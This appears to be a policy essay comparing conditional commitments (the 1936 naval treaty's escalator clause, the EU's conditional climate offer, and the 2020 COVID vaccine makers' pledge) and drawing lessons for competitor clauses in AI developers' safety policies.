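In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It still allowed underground tests because the governments could not agree on inspections. Experts had concluded in 1958 that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton, but only 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The United States had long wanted about 20 inspections a year in Soviet territory to check suspicious tremors, and the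 Soviet Union would accept three at most. The banned tests were easier to detect, so neither side needed those inspections for the treaty.

### Battleships, 1936 to 1938

The London Naval Treaty of 1936 bound the United States, Britain and France, but Japan, the country they worried about most, refused to sign. The text, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to a calibre of 14 inches, but both limits depended on what countries outside the treaty did.

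The 14-inch gun limit was set to rise to 16 inches if any party to the 1922 Washington naval treaty failed to accept it by April 1, 1937. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that Japan had declined on March 27 (Hansard, 1937), and the limit rose.

The treaty's "escalator clause" was more elaborate. If an outsider authorised, built or acquired a ship beyond the limits, each member could exceed them as far as it thought its national security required. First it had to:

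1. tell the other members exactly how far it meant to go, and why;
2. consult them, with the aim of keeping any departure as small as possible;
3. wait three months from the first notice.

Britain hoped the clause would deter Japan. In 1937 it planned to ask Japan not to do anything that would make others invoke the clause and "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground", according to a telegram published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. That November, Japan secretly laid down the *Yamato*, a far larger battleship than the treaty allowed.

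The members suspected something like this but couldn't prove it. In February 1938 Britain asked Japan for assurances and warned that it would take silence as a sign that Japan was exceeding the limits. Japan refused, replying that there was "no logical reasoning" in treating secrecy as proof. A Japanese spokesman told reporters that countries with smaller resources needed more secrecy (Evening Star, 1938).

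The Americans privately accepted part of the Japanese argument. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, a telegram of March 8, Hull (1938) admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. Johnson, the American diplomat in London, wrote in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* that France couldn't confirm the reports either and feared what would follow from the first departure. Britain and the United States invoked the clause anyway. They argued in notes, summarised in Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, that Japan's refusal left them no alternative but to believe the reports. France said it would not use the clause unless another European power exceeded the limit, so members of the same treaty differed on whose shipbuilding would justify using it.

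The suspicion was correct, but the estimates were much too low. The *Yamato* displaced about 65,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, according to a US Navy history hosted by ibiblio. In November 1941 the American naval attaché in Tokyo was still reporting a 40,000-ton ship with 16-inch guns, according to US archival records cited in Warshipsresearch's *Japan intended to launch two battleships in 1941* (2024).

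On June 30, 1938, the three members raised the limit to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. The Americans had wanted no upper limit, while Britain had wanted a lower one. Britain's navy minister told Parliament that 45,000 was the lowest figure they could agree on (Hansard, 1938). He added that Britain would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped other European powers would do the same. Germany signed a matching protocol that day, and Italy accepted the new limit in December.

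The clause didn't deter Japan, which had fewer ships than its rivals and wanted each to be more powerful. It gave the members grounds to loosen their own limit, but it also restricted how far they loosened it. They raised the limit by 29 percent, while the *Yamato* exceeded the old one by 86 percent. Some of that restraint was luck, because the members might have gone further if they had known the ship's real size. War began in Europe 14 months later, so nobody can tell how long the new limit would have held.

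### The EU's offer to cut more

In March 2007, EU leaders promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 20 percent below 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered 30 percent if other developed countries committed to comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately.

The EU met its unconditional target, which it had put into law in 2009 with a cap on emissions from power stations and heavy industry and national targets for most other emissions. By 2019 emissions were about a quarter below their 1990 level, and in 2020 they were about 31 percent below it, partly because of the pandemic. The 2008 financial crisis had also made the target easier to reach, so the law was not the only reason the EU met it.

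The conditional part never took effect. The EU repeated the offer around the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009 but never judged that others had done enough. The leaders had not defined "comparable" and would themselves decide whether others had met it. The offer was also too small to put much pressure on anyone. The extra ten percentage points amounted to roughly 1 percent of the world's emissions, a small reward for the United States or China to weigh against the cost of changing its own energy supply.

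The condition may even have held the EU back. In May 2010 the European Commission estimated that the recession had reduced the cost of the 20 percent target from €70 billion to €48 billion a year by 2020. A 30 percent cut would cost €81 billion a year, €11 billion more than the EU had originally expected to pay for the 20 percent cut. Some governments, notably Poland's, opposed going further and could reasonably cite the lack of comparable offers from abroad, though they would probably have resisted the cost anyway.

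In 2014, the EU set its next target, promising to cut emissions by at least 40 percent by 2030 whatever other countries did. In 2020, it raised the target to at least 55 percent.

### The vaccine makers' pledge

On September 8, 2020, the heads of nine companies promised to seek approval or emergency authorisation for a COVID-19 vaccine only after a Phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing, showed it was safe and effective. The trial had to meet the requirements of expert regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The pledge, in Merck's *Biopharma Leaders Unite to Stand with Science* (2020), makes no exception for a company whose rival applies early.

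Russia had already approved the Gamaleya Institute's vaccine in August, before its Phase 3 trial began. Health Policy Watch's *Nine Biopharma Companies Sign Pledge* noted that neither Gamaleya nor the Chinese developer Sinovac signed the pledge. If the pledge had included a clause letting signatories lower their standards when a competitor did, the nine companies might have cited Russia as a reason to apply early. It had no such clause, and none of the nine applied to the FDA before having Phase 3 results.

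The drugmakers' pledge was less strict than it sounded. In *Drugmakers, FDA try to build public confidence in COVID vaccine decisions*, Mezher (2020) pointed out that a company could still apply using early results, before its trial was complete. Eric Topol, a medical researcher, called this "a serious disappointment". Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School objected that the pledge didn't describe what kind of Phase 3 trial would qualify.

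The FDA supplied the missing detail in October, when it disclosed that it wanted at least two months of safety data on trial participants. The White House had blocked the formal release of that standard (WHYY, *FDA discloses vaccine guidelines blocked by White House*), and many people feared that President Trump would push the agency to authorise a vaccine before the November election. Only Pfizer could have applied before the election, and it said it had not objected to the stricter rule, according to Fierce Pharma's *After White House seeks to block tougher COVID-19 vaccine guidelines* (2020). Pfizer applied on November 20, with its results and the two months of data. The FDA authorised the vaccine on December 11, after regulators in Britain, Canada, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had acted, as RAPS's *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine* reported.

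The pledge probably had little effect on when companies applied, because the FDA could have rejected an application that came too soon. The pledge may have helped the FDA resist the White House, since a company that had just signed would have been embarrassed to ask for a lower standard. The companies also had a common interest in restraint, because one bad vaccine could have frightened people away from every company's vaccine.

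### How the four compare

| Promise | Whose conduct mattered | Could others see a breach? | Who stood behind it | What the condition did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | The other nuclear powers, with France's position unclear | Yes for most atmospheric tests, less reliably underground | Nobody | Helped start the pause, but didn't prevent the Soviet resumption |
| Naval treaty | Any country outside the treaty | Poorly | Nobody above the governments | Failed to deter Japan and excused a limited weakening |
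| EU climate target | Other developed countries and the more advanced developing ones | Yes, but "comparable" was open to dispute | EU law, for the 20 percent only | Had little effect abroad and may have discouraged a larger cut |
| Vaccine pledge | No rival's | Yes, because companies had to apply to a regulator | The FDA and other regulators | There was no condition |

The EU's floor and the vaccine pledge, the two promises that lasted until they had served their purpose, both had legal force, and neither depended on what rivals did. This suggests that unconditional promises may last longer, but four cases are too few to separate the effect of making a promise conditional from the effect of having a regulator. Governments may also attach conditions mainly to the promises they find hardest to keep. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban shows that pressure on outsiders can work when it costs them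 something.

### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers could copy the procedure in the escalator clause. Before using a competitor clause to lower a safeguard, a developer would announce how far it planned to lower it and why, then wait. OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement but sets no waiting period. Three months would be long in an industry where the leading American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months, but even one month would give rivals, employees and governments time to object. Publishing the notice carries little antitrust risk, though consulting rivals about how far to lower the safeguard would carry more.

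Developers should also decide in advance how to interpret silence, which the 1936 treaty left undefined. When Britain asked Japan for assurances in 1938, it said how it would interpret silence. But the treaty's escape clause required an actual oversized ship, so Britain and the United States had to read the clause loosely to act on Japan's refusal. Rival developers would face much the same problem if one of them refused to let evaluators in.

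Like the EU's offer, Anthropic's current policy sets a lower standard that applies whatever its rivals do, and stronger duties that apply only if they meet certain conditions. If the EU's experience is any guide, people should judge such a policy mainly by the lower standard, because the stronger duties may never apply. A small, definite condition, such as one named rival adopting one named safeguard, would be more likely to be met.

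The moratorium offers some support to defenders of removing clauses. Eisenhower was free to resume testing in November 1958 and chose not to, and three governments tolerated tests by a fourth that was far behind them. Frontier developers could likewise ignore a careless company that lags well behind, at least where its models add little danger. But the moratorium also shows how quickly a pause can end. Eisenhower said that American laboratories would continue their weapons research during the suspension, and the Soviet Union was ready to test as soon as it announced its decision. A developer that kept improving its algorithms during a training pause could abandon the pause just as quickly, and its rivals might need months to catch up.

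A breach would usually be harder to detect in AI than in these cases. Other countries can detect traces of an atmospheric explosion, and a vaccine maker has to show its data to a regulator. An internal AI model is easier to conceal, as was the size of the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, which foreign navies misjudged for years. Evaluators inside AI companies could make breaches easier to detect, whereas Japan never admitted comparable inspectors.

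The vaccine pledge is the hardest to copy, even though its signatories, as private companies in a race, had the most in common with AI developers. A vaccine was worth almost nothing to its maker until a regulator accepted it, whereas a frontier developer can use a new model in its own research without anyone's approval and benefit from it the same day.
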